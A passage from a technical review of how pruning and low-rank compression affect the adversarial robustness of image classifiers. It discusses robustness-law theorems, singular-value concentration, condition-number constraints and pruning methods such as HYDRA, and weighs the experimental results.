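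It is also unclear whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved a lower floor, of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, for any inputs in a bounded region and any distance measure, including $\ell_\infty$. For VGG16, $\sqrt{n/p}$ is 0.06 before pruning and 0.6 after 99% pruning, both too low to matter. They also proved a floor of order $n^{1/d}$ for networks of any size, but with $d$ set to CIFAR-10's full dimension, this is 1.004.

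So the factor $d$, which makes the law require so many parameters, depends on how the images are distributed. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a good robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with the 100 million to 1 billion in use when they wrote. But Wu and colleagues think that about as many parameters as images may be enough, and point out that models with 10 to 100 million parameters can already fit ImageNet robustly.

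Bubeck and Sellke also compared their law with the MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". MNIST images vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels would allow, so the comparison assumes an effective dimension of 15 to 150. Under the law, a robust network then needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke considered their law a better match for these results than the classical rule of one parameter per equation.

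However, the jump is weak evidence for the law, because Ye and colleagues obtained a robust network with the smallest of these architectures by pruning a larger one. The smallest architecture is a quarter as wide as the one with 200,000 parameters, so it has roughly 13,000 parameters, fewer than one for every four training images. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns $\ell_2$ distance and the steepest point of a function, but it suggests that the law is a poor guide to how small a robust MNIST classifier can be.

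The function's steepest point may also have little effect on robustness at new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all its training labels and still be almost flat on average, with steep spikes at the training points. Its Lipschitz constant is large, but an attacker would gain almost nothing from a small change to a typical new input. Robust test accuracy depends on how far new images are from the decision boundary, which a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant does not determine.

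### From steepness to distance

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. This suits classifiers better, because rescaling a network's scores changes the Lipschitz constant but not the distance. They considered a finite set of classifiers and defined $p$ as the logarithm of their number, which is roughly the number of bits in a quantised network. If a classifier's training error is below the lowest true error rate in the set by at least $\gamma$, and $p$ is at least $n$, its average distance $S$ is at most of order

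$$S \;\lesssim\; \max\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},\;\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{d}}\right)$$

As long as the first term is larger, dividing $p$ by 100 lowers this ceiling by a factor of 10. The average covers new inputs as well as training ones, so the result limits robust test accuracy. For example, if the average distance is 0.1, at most a fifth of inputs can be more than 0.5 from the boundary, so robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.5 can't exceed 20%.

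But this ceiling has little to do with the network's size under the simple form of isoperimetry. Distance to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a smooth function, so isoperimetry makes it nearly constant. If the classifier gives each label to a substantial share of inputs, that constant must be close to zero. Nearly every input is then within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the boundary, however large the network is. The ceiling matters more when the data consist of separate clusters, such as one for each class. Von Berg and colleagues note that their method extends to such mixtures.

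They also trained networks of various widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each labelled at least 99% of its training images correctly, and estimated the average distance by attacking with larger and larger perturbations. The distance increased with width and then levelled off. This fits the theorem, but the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they are far from useful robust classifiers. The estimate also relies on attacks, which Lee and Chandrakasan found can overstate the robustness of wide networks in particular.

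### From training images to new ones

Apart from the ceiling on average distance, the theorems so far limit how well a network of a given size can fit its training data. Robust accuracy on new images is harder to analyse, and Bubeck and Sellke called its connection to their law "a fantastic open problem".

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, addressed part of it. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has mean squared error $\hat{R}$ on its training data, and an attacker can move each input by a distance $r$. The attack can change each output by at most $Lr$, so the error on attacked training data is at most $(\sqrt{\hat{R}} + Lr)^2$. On new data, the error can't be lower than the noise variance $\sigma^2$, with or without an attack. The gap between robust test error and robust training error is therefore at least

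$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat{R}} + Lr\right)^2$$

With a noise variance of 0.25, a training error of 0.04 and $Lr = 0.1$, robust training error is at most 0.09 and the gap is at least 0.16. A smooth function that has fitted the noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than on new data. But the noise alone produces this gap, and the formula gives a larger one when there is no attacker and $r$ is zero. The formula also doesn't include the number of parameters, because More and colleagues considered all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. The result connects smooth fitting to robust test error but doesn't show that a smaller network has a larger gap.

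Having as many parameters as the law requires doesn't guarantee robustness either, because robustness also depends on the network's architecture and training. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on two simplified kinds of network. One kind reaches the law's limit on smoothness once it has about $nd$ parameters, while the other, which uses random features, stays sensitive to small changes in its input however large it is.

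Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved the strongest result about new data in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. For two well-separated classes, a moderately large ReLU network can achieve high robust accuracy on its training data, but its robust error on new data can stay above a fixed level unless its size is exponential in $d$. If the data lie on a surface of only $k$ dimensions, a network of size $e^{O(k)}$ is enough for low robust error.

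Being too small could therefore explain why the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues did so much better on attacked training images than on attacked test images, but too few training images could produce the same gap.

The network size their theorem requires depends heavily on $k$. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If the required size were exactly $e^k$, a $k$ of 10 would require about 22,000 parameters and a $k$ of 40 about $2 \times 10^{17}$. The constant in the exponent is unknown, and doubling it would square both numbers. Like the VC bounds, the exponential lower bound concerns the hardest data that meet the theorem's conditions, and nobody has shown that photographs are that hard.

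## The case that compression concentrates sensitivity

In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the training that makes a network easy to compress also makes it very sensitive to a few directions of change in its input. An attacker can find those directions, but ordinary images mostly don't differ along them. If so, a network can lose robustness because of how its weights are arranged, even when it has enough capacity.

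### Strong directions

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. The matrix stretches or shrinks the input along a set of perpendicular directions, each by a factor called a singular value. The largest singular value is the operator norm $\|W\|_2$, and no change to the input can grow by more than this factor. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ measures the overall size of the weights and is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. That sum also equals the sum of the squared singular values.

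Suppose two matrices each have 100 singular values and a Frobenius norm of 1. In the first, every singular value is 0.1. In the second, four are 0.5 and the other 96 are zero. The second matrix is easy to compress because discarding the 96 zero directions doesn't change it. But an attacker can choose a perturbation along one of the other four directions, which the matrix scales by 0.5, five times the most that the first matrix allows.

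Both stretch a random change by the same typical (root-mean-square) amount, 0.1, which is the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of directions. Concentrating the stretch in four of the hundred directions doesn't raise this amount, because little of a random change lies along those four. This is how clean accuracy could survive while robustness falls.

Images are not random, however. If the four strong directions are also the ones that carry a picture's content, the layer amplifies the picture as well, and the attacker gains nothing relative to it. For an image $x$ and a perturbation $a$, the attacker gains when

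$$\frac{\|Wa\|}{\|Wx\|} > \frac{\|a\|}{\|x\|}$$

so the explanation needs evidence that attacks line up with the strong directions better than images do.

### The measure and the bound

Barsbey and colleagues call a list of numbers compressible if its $k$ largest entries account for nearly all of its total magnitude. For singular values, the leftover $e$ is the sum of the values outside the top $k$, divided by the sum of all of them. A small $e$ at a small $k$ means high compressibility. The spread $b$ measures how uneven the top $k$ values are, and is defined so that the $k$-th largest equals $(1-b)$ times the largest. At $k = 2$, the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both have a leftover of 2/14, or about 0.14, but the spread is 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second.

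For a matrix with $h$ singular values, the bound is

$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-e}{1-b}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

The top $k$ values add up to $(1-e)$ times the total, and each is at least $(1-b)$ times the largest, so the largest is at most $\frac{1-e}{(1-b)k}$ times the total. The total is at most $\sqrt{h}$ times the Frobenius norm, which gives the bound. With the Frobenius norm held fixed, the bound rises as fewer directions account for the same share of the total or as the top $k$ values become more uneven.

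A ceiling can be far too high. For the matrix with 100 equal values, the bound gives exactly 0.1. For the one with four, it gives 2.5, although the true figure is 0.5 and no matrix with a Frobenius norm of 1 can stretch anything by more than 1. An appendix to the paper has a more convincing result, a floor:

$$\|W\|_2 \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{1-he^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F$$

This is exact for both matrices. If the other 96 directions held 5% of the total instead of nothing, the floor would still be 0.43. So a matrix that keeps its overall size while a few directions come to hold most of it must become sensitive to some change in its input.

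In a network with many layers, the layers' stretches multiply fully only if each layer's strongest output direction matches the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. Barsbey and colleagues multiply their layer bounds, with a correction factor of at most 1 for each pair of neighbouring layers that don't line up. In a small network whose rank they varied, the result had a correlation of 0.947 with the extra loss that an attack caused, but it was about ten times too high. It can rank networks by vulnerability, at least in that experiment, but it doesn't accurately measure how robust a given network is.

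### Networks with the same number of weights

In the first experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They added a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which pushes most of them towards zero, and rescaled the weights at every step to keep the Frobenius norm constant. With a stronger penalty, they could discard more singular directions without losing accuracy, but accuracy under attack fell sharply even before they discarded any.

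They then checked the mechanism. As the penalty grew, the attacks lined up more closely with the strongest directions, and the change an attack made to the hidden layer's output grew relative to the output for the clean image. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, attacks on 100 images used all of the top 20 directions without the penalty but only a few with it. For one image, PGD had converged on a single strong direction by its sixth step. An attack that uses only the network's output scores also found the strong directions, after about 200 steps.

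The clearest numbers come from two transformers pretrained on ImageNet. They were fine-tuned on a new dataset with a penalty that favored concentrating each layer's weights in a few neurons. The perturbation limit was 2/255, compared with the usual 8/255.

| Strength of penalty | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 (clean / robust) | Swin transformer, SVHN (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% / 38.3% | 88.9% / 38.4% |
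| 0.01 | 89.3% / 21.9% | 88.0% / 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% / 12.3% | 88.1% / 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% / 11.1% | 87.5% / 8.3% |

At the strongest penalty, the Swin transformer lost 1.4 percentage points of clean accuracy and 30.1 points of robust accuracy. Robust accuracy also fell more as a share of its starting value.

When Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using PGD at 8/255 to perturb half of each batch, robustness was higher overall but still fell as the penalty on neurons grew. The clean half of the batch may have helped maintain clean accuracy, as it may have in earlier experiments with mixed batches.

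All these comparisons are between unpruned networks with the same architecture and number of weights, so a shortage of weights can't explain the differences. Reduced capacity could still explain them, because a penalty that drives most neurons close to zero leaves the network working with fewer of them, which shrinks its effective size without changing its parameter count.

Universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many images, are harder to explain that way, because a network that was merely too small would have no obvious reason to have the same weakness on many images. If a layer has a few strong directions that don't depend on the image, one perturbation should work on many images. Barsbey and colleagues found that concentrating a network's weights and enlarging all of them both made ordinary attacks more effective, but only concentrating them made universal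 perturbations more effective. When they trained networks against universal perturbations, the spread $b$ fell much further than under ordinary adversarial training.

The weakness also carried over to a new task when a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 had its final layer retrained to classify CIFAR-10, with all other layers frozen. The more compressible the original network was, the less robust the new classifier was.

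### From compressible networks to compressed ones

Most of this evidence concerns networks that would be easy to compress. Compressing them is a separate step, and pruning alone does not concentrate sensitivity. If 96 of the values are discarded from the matrix with 100 values of 0.1, the other four stay at 0.1. The Frobenius norm drops to 0.2, and the largest stretch is unchanged. Later training would have to enlarge the surviving values fivefold to reach 0.5. The explanation therefore depends on what happens to the weights before or after pruning.

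Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks, one trained with the penalty to prepare it for pruning and one without. Before pruning, the network without the penalty had higher clean and robust accuracy. At high pruning ratios it lost most of both, while the penalised network lost considerably less. But no pruned version of the penalised network matched the unpruned network trained without the penalty.

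They also pruned an adversarially trained ResNet18 and then fine-tuned it. As they pruned more, robustness after fine-tuning fell much faster than clean accuracy. This is what we would expect if the surviving weights grow to make up for the missing ones, but the first version of the experiment has a simpler explanation. They fine-tuned on ordinary images until accuracy on ordinary validation images stopped improving, which is likely to reduce a robust network's robustness even without pruning. The second version is better evidence because they used adversarial fine-tuning and found the same pattern.

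But it conflicts with the filter-pruning results of Sehwag and colleagues, whose retrained networks lost a larger share of their clean accuracy than of their robust accuracy. Part of the difference may come from the clean images in Barsbey and colleagues' fine-tuning batches, or from the weaker attack Sehwag and colleagues used.

If concentrated weights are the problem, spreading them out should help. Barsbey and colleagues tested two repairs on pruned networks:

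- Instead of removing the same share of filters from every layer, they fixed the leftover $e$ and kept as many filters in each layer as that required. A layer that spreads its weight over many filters then keeps more of them.
- During training, they penalised differences in size among the largest 5% of filters in each layer. This lowers the spread $b$ without making the layer less compressible.

Both repairs improved robust accuracy after pruning, but they also improved clean accuracy. The first distributes pruning better across layers, which would probably help even if strong directions had nothing to do with robustness. The second follows more directly from the bound.

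Two pruning methods offer indirect support. HARP and another method that prunes groups of kernels both produced networks with smaller operator norms than their baselines, though neither was designed to. HARP's baseline had standard training, so adversarial training could explain its smaller norms, but the other method doesn't use adversarial training.

### Low-rank networks and condition numbers

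*Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) made a related argument earlier about low-rank factorisation. Their argument uses the condition number of a matrix, its largest singular value divided by its smallest nonzero one. When they trained LeNet5 on MNIST with 80% of the parameters removed, the condition numbers of the low-rank layers grew drastically, while those of the full network grew moderately. They suggest that the few remaining singular values grow very large to compensate for the missing parameters.

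If a layer has a high condition number, a small relative change to its input can cause a large relative change in its output. Suppose a layer scales one direction by 1 and another by 0.01. An input of length 1 along the weak direction produces an output of length 0.01. Adding a perturbation of length 0.01 along the strong direction changes the output by 0.01, so a 1% change to the input causes a 100% change in the output.

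Their method, CondLR, writes each weight matrix as $USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are tall, thin matrices with perpendicular columns of length 1 and $S$ is a small square matrix, so the singular values of $S$ are those of the whole matrix. After each training step, the method moves any singular value outside a narrow band to the band's edge, which keeps the condition number below a chosen limit. The table gives results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, with a perturbation limit of about 1.5/255.

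| Parameters removed | Method | Limit on condition number | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ordinary training | none | 90.87% | 46.40% |
| none | Cayley SGD | 1 | 89.65% | 45.08% |
| 50% | plain low-rank | none | 89.95% | 38.56% |
| 50% | CondLR | 1.5 | 89.99% | 48.70% |
| 50% | CondLR | 1.1 | 91.17% | 52.12% |
| 50% | CondLR | 1 | 91.31% | 41.57% |
| 80% | plain low-rank | none | 88.06% | 32.34% |
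| 80% | CondLR | 1.1 | 90.63% | 37.60% |
| 80% | CondLR | 1 | 90.54% | 42.37% |

Plain low-rank training with half the parameters kept 99% of the full network's clean accuracy and 83% of its accuracy under attack. With equally few parameters and a limit of 1.1, CondLR beat the full network on both. This comparison separates the effects of arrangement and size more cleanly than comparisons between unpruned networks, because the low-rank networks have about the same number of parameters and no penalty has switched off any of their neurons.

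Lowering the condition number didn't always improve robustness, though. At 50% compression, a condition number of 1, the lowest possible, gave much worse results under attack than a limit of 1.1 or even 1.5. In the uncompressed network, a condition number of 1 brought no benefit. All the networks had standard training, and the attack was FGSM, which is weak, so the experiment doesn't show whether conditioning would protect an adversarially trained network from PGD.

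*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replaces the hard limit with a penalty that pulls the singular values of $S$ closer together. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack were both significantly lower when the penalty was used with LoRA, a low-rank method that doesn't keep the columns of the outer matrices perpendicular. That makes sense, because without perpendicular columns the outer matrices can amplify some directions more than others, even when the singular values of $S$ are nearly equal.

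Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, apply the idea to pruning single weights. They argue that moderate sparsity makes a network less sensitive by shrinking its weight matrices, but that at high sparsity the condition number rises sharply and takes over as the main influence on robustness. Their theorem relates the condition number $\kappa(W)$ to the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the difference between two labels' scores:

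$$\frac{L}{2\|W\|} \le \kappa(W)$$

They conclude that $\kappa$ must rise as pruning makes $\|W\|$ smaller, but $L$ shrinks as well. The proof treats the network as a single linear layer, for which $L$ can't exceed $2\|W\|$, so the left side of the inequality is at most 1. Since every condition number is at least 1, the inequality holds for any layer and doesn't imply that $\kappa$ rises.

Their definition also makes the condition number infinite if pruning sets a whole row of the matrix to zero, even though a neuron with no incoming weights always gives the same output and so can't be exploited by an attacker. Savostianova and colleagues use a condition number that excludes zero singular values, which avoids this problem.

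The experiments are more useful than the theorem. Feng and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at two levels of sparsity, with and without what they call a condition number constraint. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Pruning | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.92% | 54.09% |
| 95% | 45.61% | 53.54% |

Without the constraint, going from 90% to 95% pruning lowered robust accuracy by 4.3 points. With it, the same step lowered robust accuracy by about half a point, while clean accuracy fell faster, from 89.64% to 84.90%.

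Despite its name, the constraint penalizes the logarithm of each layer's squared Frobenius norm. Halving every weight would lower the penalty without changing the condition number. Feng and colleagues did find lower condition numbers during training with their method, but the gain in robustness could come from smaller weights instead. The result still shows that a training penalty can prevent much of the loss of robustness at a fixed number of weights.

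Low-rank compression can also reduce the accuracy a model loses under attack. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, factorised the language model LLaMA-2 13B and compared its accuracy on ordinary sentences with its accuracy on sentences that an attacker had subtly reworded. Compression had mixed effects, but it often narrowed the gap between the two. This is consistent with the fact that discarding the smallest singular values of a trained matrix can't raise the largest one. But the test was easy for the compressed models, because it used a ready-made collection of reworded sentences, so the attacker couldn't search for each compressed model's own strong directions. The gap can also narrow because a model that has become worse on ordinary sentences has less accuracy to lose.

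### Pruning single weights

Much of the evidence that robustness falls first comes from unstructured pruning and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where Barsbey and colleagues' explanation applies least well. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, an attacker's influence on a neuron is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so the relevant norm of a layer, $\|W\|_\infty$, is the largest such sum of any neuron in it. A layer becomes vulnerable when a few neurons have much larger weights than the rest.

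Sparsity within a neuron has the opposite effect. Suppose a neuron has 100 incoming weights whose squares add up to 1. If the weights are equal in size, each is 0.1 and the absolute values add up to 10. If only four are nonzero and equal in size, each is 0.5 and they add up to 2, so the attacker has a fifth of the influence. The $\ell_\infty$ bound includes both effects:

$$\|W\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{1-e}{1-b}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{hk_r}+he_r}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

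Here $k$, $e$ and $b$ describe how concentrated the layer's weight is in a few neurons, and $h$ is the layer's width. Within a single neuron, $k_r$ is the number of weights that matter most, and $e_r$ is what the others contribute. Concentrating the layer in fewer neurons raises the bound, but making each neuron sparser lowers it.

Barsbey and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty that encourages sparsity in individual weights. The penalty offset some of the robustness loss under $\ell_\infty$ attacks in networks whose weights were concentrated in a few neurons. It did not help against $\ell_2$ attacks on networks with few strong singular directions.

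Removing a weight can never increase the sum of absolute values for any neuron, so pruning single weights can't by itself raise a layer's $\ell_\infty$ norm. It can raise the $\ell_2$ norm. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix stretches every direction by 1.41. Deleting one weight raises the largest stretch to 1.62 and lowers the smallest to 0.62, because the deleted weight had partly cancelled the effect of another.

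The pruning results only partly fit this division. In the MNIST experiments of Wang and colleagues, removing filters reduced robust accuracy far more than removing single weights did, as the explanation predicts. But HYDRA, which removes only single weights, left the gap between clean and robust accuracy almost unchanged in VGG16 and widened it greatly in the ResNet18 of the S2AP experiments. Concentration in a few neurons could still have developed in that ResNet18 if pruning removed the weights of most neurons and retraining enlarged those of the rest. Nobody has published the layer norms that would show whether this happened.

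### Networks with normalisation layers

Bounds built from layer norms have a further weakness in networks that use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its typical size across a batch of images. Doubling all the weights before a normalisation layer doubles the features, and the normalisation then cancels the change. The Frobenius norm of those weights has no direct effect on what the network computes, so fixing or penalising it guarantees nothing about sensitivity.

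*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the norms of a network's weight matrices can badly understate its sensitivity. It constructs networks whose sensitivity grows exponentially with depth, even though no weight matrix stretches any vector by a factor of more than 1. The growth comes from pairs of nearly identical inputs, one of which has slightly more independent directions than the other, because normalisation enlarges that difference at every layer.

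Random small changes showed no such growth in their experiments, which fits the idea that a network can be stable under ordinary variation but vulnerable to attack. In a ResNet56 trained on CIFAR-10, noise confined to an image's own singular directions did much less damage than pixel noise of the same strength. The theorem concerns the worst case and assumes normalisation with statistics from the current batch, whereas a deployed classifier usually uses fixed averages stored during training. Even so, it means an engineer can't establish that a pruned network is robust by checking its weight matrices one layer at a time.

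## The case that the pruning rule and the training route decide

A pruned network may lack robustness even when a network of its size could be robust, because the pruning rule kept the wrong weights or retraining stopped at a poor solution. If this is the main cause, networks with the same architecture and number of weights should differ widely in robust accuracy, depending on how they were pruned and trained.

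### How HYDRA chooses weights

Magnitude pruning assumes that small weights matter little. Sehwag and colleagues point out that this assumption comes from standard training, and that nothing guarantees it for a network that must resist attack. Their method, HYDRA, learns which weights to keep. It looks for the mask $m$ that gives the lowest adversarial loss:

$$\min_{m}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta \odot m,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right] \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ ones in } m$$

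Here $\theta \odot m$ multiplies each weight by its mask value. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Give every weight a score, equal to the weight divided by the largest absolute weight in its layer and multiplied by a constant for that layer.
3. Freeze the weights and train the scores on adversarial images. The forward calculation uses only the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values, with the same share kept in every layer. The gradient step updates all the scores, including those of weights that are currently out, so a weight can come back.
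4. Turn the final scores into a mask, and retrain the surviving weights adversarially from the values they had after step 1.

The search in step 3 starts from the mask that magnitude pruning would produce, because the initial scores are proportional to the weights. The search takes 20 passes over the data, so the whole procedure requires about 1.1 times as much computation as magnitude pruning.

Sehwag and colleagues compared four ways of reaching the same sparsity in VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The dense network had 82.7% clean and 51.9% robust accuracy. In the row for random scores, the initial scores come from one of four common random distributions, all of which gave similar results.

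| Method (clean / robust) | 90% pruning | 95% pruning | 99% pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
| HYDRA with random initial scores | 74.8% / 45.2% | 72.5% / 42.3% | 65.4% / 36.8% |
| HYDRA | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

At 99% pruning, all four networks have about 153,000 weights, yet their robust accuracy ranges from 24.6% to 41.7%. The network trained from scratch is 27.3 points less robust than the dense one, and HYDRA recovers 17.1 of those points. Most of the loss in the first row therefore comes from choosing or training the weights poorly rather than from having too few.

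The starting scores matter as much as the search. At 90% and 95% pruning, random initial scores did no better than training from scratch, because the search converged slowly and to a worse mask. Sehwag and colleagues write that random scores did even worse than training from scratch, but in their table, random scores at 99% pruning did far better than training from scratch and also beat magnitude pruning.

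One experiment skipped step 4 to measure the mask's effect without retraining. At 99% pruning, HYDRA's mask alone gave 66.8% clean and 35.8% robust accuracy, with every surviving weight still at its original value. Magnitude pruning did worse even after full retraining. Like magnitude pruning, the learned masks remove most of the very small weights, but they also remove some large weights while keeping smaller ones.

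But a better mask doesn't help robustness more than clean accuracy. At 99% pruning, HYDRA beats magnitude pruning by 10.0 points in clean accuracy and 7.6 in robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues also compared HYDRA with the method of Ye and colleagues on six other architectures at 99% pruning, and clean accuracy gained more points than robust accuracy in all six. The most extreme case was MobileNet-v2, an already very compact network, where the older method left both accuracies at 10.0% and HYDRA reached 39.7% clean and 26.4% robust. Poor pruning can therefore explain why pruned networks lose so much of both accuracies, but it explains less well why they would lose robustness first.

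### Robust sub-networks inside fragile ones

Sehwag and colleagues then used the mask search on networks trained for other objectives. They removed half the weights from VGG16 networks trained in three different ways and did not retrain them. Each entry in the last three columns comes from a separate sub-network, which they searched for with that column's measure alone as the target.

| Training of the full network | Full network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Verified accuracy (smoothing) |
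|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% clean | 95.0% | 43.5% | 53.0% |
| Adversarial | 51.9% robust | 94.1% | 51.4% | 63.6% |
| Randomised smoothing | 61.1% verified | 93.7% | 48.8% | 60.7% |

The network with standard training had 0% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Removing half of its weights and leaving the rest unchanged raised this to 43.5%, not far behind the adversarially trained VGG16.

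The search is itself a kind of adversarial training. It minimizes the adversarial loss, but it can only keep each weight or set it to zero. Choosing which half of the 15.3 million weights to keep still gives it about 15 million bits of freedom. The search can also undo adversarial training. Masking half of the adversarially trained network's weights raised its clean accuracy from 82.7% to 94.1%.

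The result shows that robustness can come entirely from the choice of which weights to keep. It is weak evidence of how small a robust network can be, because the sub-network still has more than seven million weights, and an adversarially trained VGG16 keeps 49.5% robust accuracy with a fifth as many.

Other researchers looked for robust sub-networks in networks with random, untrained weights. Piras and colleagues retested one such method, RST, and found robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 between 14% and 27%, depending on the network and the pruning ratio. They could not reproduce the published results, falling about 15 points short.

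### Pruning a large network or training a small one

Ye and colleagues asked whether pruning is necessary, or whether one could train a small robust network directly. Earlier research on standard training had found that a small network trained from scratch often does as well as a pruned one of the same shape.

Their method combines adversarial training and pruning using an optimisation technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps the weights, a sparse copy of them, and a running tally of the differences between the two. Each round first trains the weights on adversarial images, with a penalty for differing from the sparse copy. It then makes a new sparse copy by adding the tally to the weights and keeping the largest results, and finally updates the tally.

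The tally can restore a weight that the sparse copy has dropped. Suppose a layer may keep only one of two weights, 0.50 and 0.40. The sparse copy is then 0.50 and 0, and the penalty pulls the second weight towards zero. If the adversarial loss opposes this pull and the weight falls only to 0.30, its tally becomes 0.30. In the next round the weight might fall to 0.25, but weight and tally now add up to 0.55. That is more than the first weight's 0.50, so the sparse copy keeps the second weight and drops the first. ATMC, the method of Gui and colleagues, builds on the same technique. Both methods still rank weights by size in the end.

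For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues removed filters to reach a given width and compared the result with a network that had that width from the start. The full-width network had 82.71% clean and 49.31% robust accuracy.

| Final width | Trained at that width (clean / robust) | Pruned from full width (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% |
| a quarter | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.85% / 47.19% |
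| an eighth | 71.16% / 42.45% | 71.80% / 42.86% |
| a sixteenth | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.17% / 37.99% |

Pruning beats direct training at every width. At a sixteenth of full width, the pruned network has 7.0 points more clean accuracy and 3.6 points more robust accuracy than the one trained directly. But the directly trained network is 14.9 points less robust than the full-width one, so pruning recovers only about a quarter of the gap. HYDRA recovered nearly two thirds of a similar gap in VGG16. The figures aren't directly comparable because HYDRA removes single weights, which leaves more freedom than removing filters.

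On MNIST, the outcome depended almost entirely on the training route, since the smallest network failed when trained directly but pruning a wider one to the same shape worked well. Ye and colleagues tested whether unlucky starting weights caused the failure. They combined seven ways of drawing those weights with several training schedules and ran each combination ten times. Only two combinations produced a working classifier, one of them in a single run out of ten, and even these were much less accurate than the pruned network. In most other runs, training stopped at a saddle point, where the loss is flat although lower values exist nearby.

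So the network size needed to find a robust solution can exceed the size needed to represent it. The difference is large on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it is modest with this method, and the small network stays far behind the large one however it was made.

### Retraining from the initial weights

If a large network is needed only for the search, it matters whether the search passes on the trained values of the surviving weights or the mask alone. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed for standard training, supports passing on the mask together with the initial weights. It holds that a large untrained network contains a sparse sub-network, called a winning ticket, that can match the full network when trained on its own from its original initial weights.

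Ye and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST by adversarially training small networks that started with weights inherited from larger ones. They concluded that inheriting starting weights can't replace pruning. For example, a network of twice the smallest width failed completely when it inherited weights from a network twice its width, but pruning the larger network to the same size with their method gave 91.77% robust accuracy.

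The results in their table are more mixed than that. The same small network reached 90.19% when it started with weights from a network four times as wide, although direct training at that size always failed. At four times the smallest width, inherited weights gave 94.66%, compared with 91.38% for direct training and 94.27% for pruning from the same larger network. Only the smallest network failed with every set of inherited weights.

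*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, by Wang and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion, and the 2022 journal version, by Liao and others from the same group, repeated it. The group trained a network adversarially for one pass over the data, removed a share of the smallest weights across the whole network, reset the rest to their initial values, and repeated this several times. They then trained the remaining weights to completion. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD.

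| Pruning | ResNet18 (clean / robust) | VGG16 (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 82.84% / 49.40% | 78.57% / 44.68% |
| 80% | 81.41% / 48.19% | 79.30% / 45.16% |
| 90% | 70.29% / 47.36% | 78.87% / 45.15% |
| 95% | 70.29% / 39.35% | 68.48% / 40.10% |

Up to 80% pruning in ResNet18 and 90% in VGG16, the reset networks match the dense ones or come close. (The identical clean accuracies for ResNet18 at 90% and 95% may be a copying error.)

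Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the pruning rule. Ye and colleagues shrank every layer by the same proportion, so a layer that started with few weights could become a bottleneck. A rule that ranks all the weights together can leave small layers almost intact. The networks also differ in size. ResNet18 at 80% pruning still has about two million weights, while the MNIST network that failed to train has roughly 13,000. The two groups may have worked on opposite sides of the size at which training starts to fail.

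Pavlitska and colleagues' review does not settle the matter, but Piras and colleagues' benchmark includes RobustBird, a method that looks for robust winning tickets early in training and then trains them from scratch. At 99% pruning and under AutoAttack, RobustBird had 37.1% robust accuracy with ResNet18 and 37.5% with VGG16. HYDRA, which keeps the trained values, had 38.8% and 35.6%. Discarding the trained values made little difference to robust accuracy, so the large network's main contribution seems to be the mask, the choice of which weights to keep.

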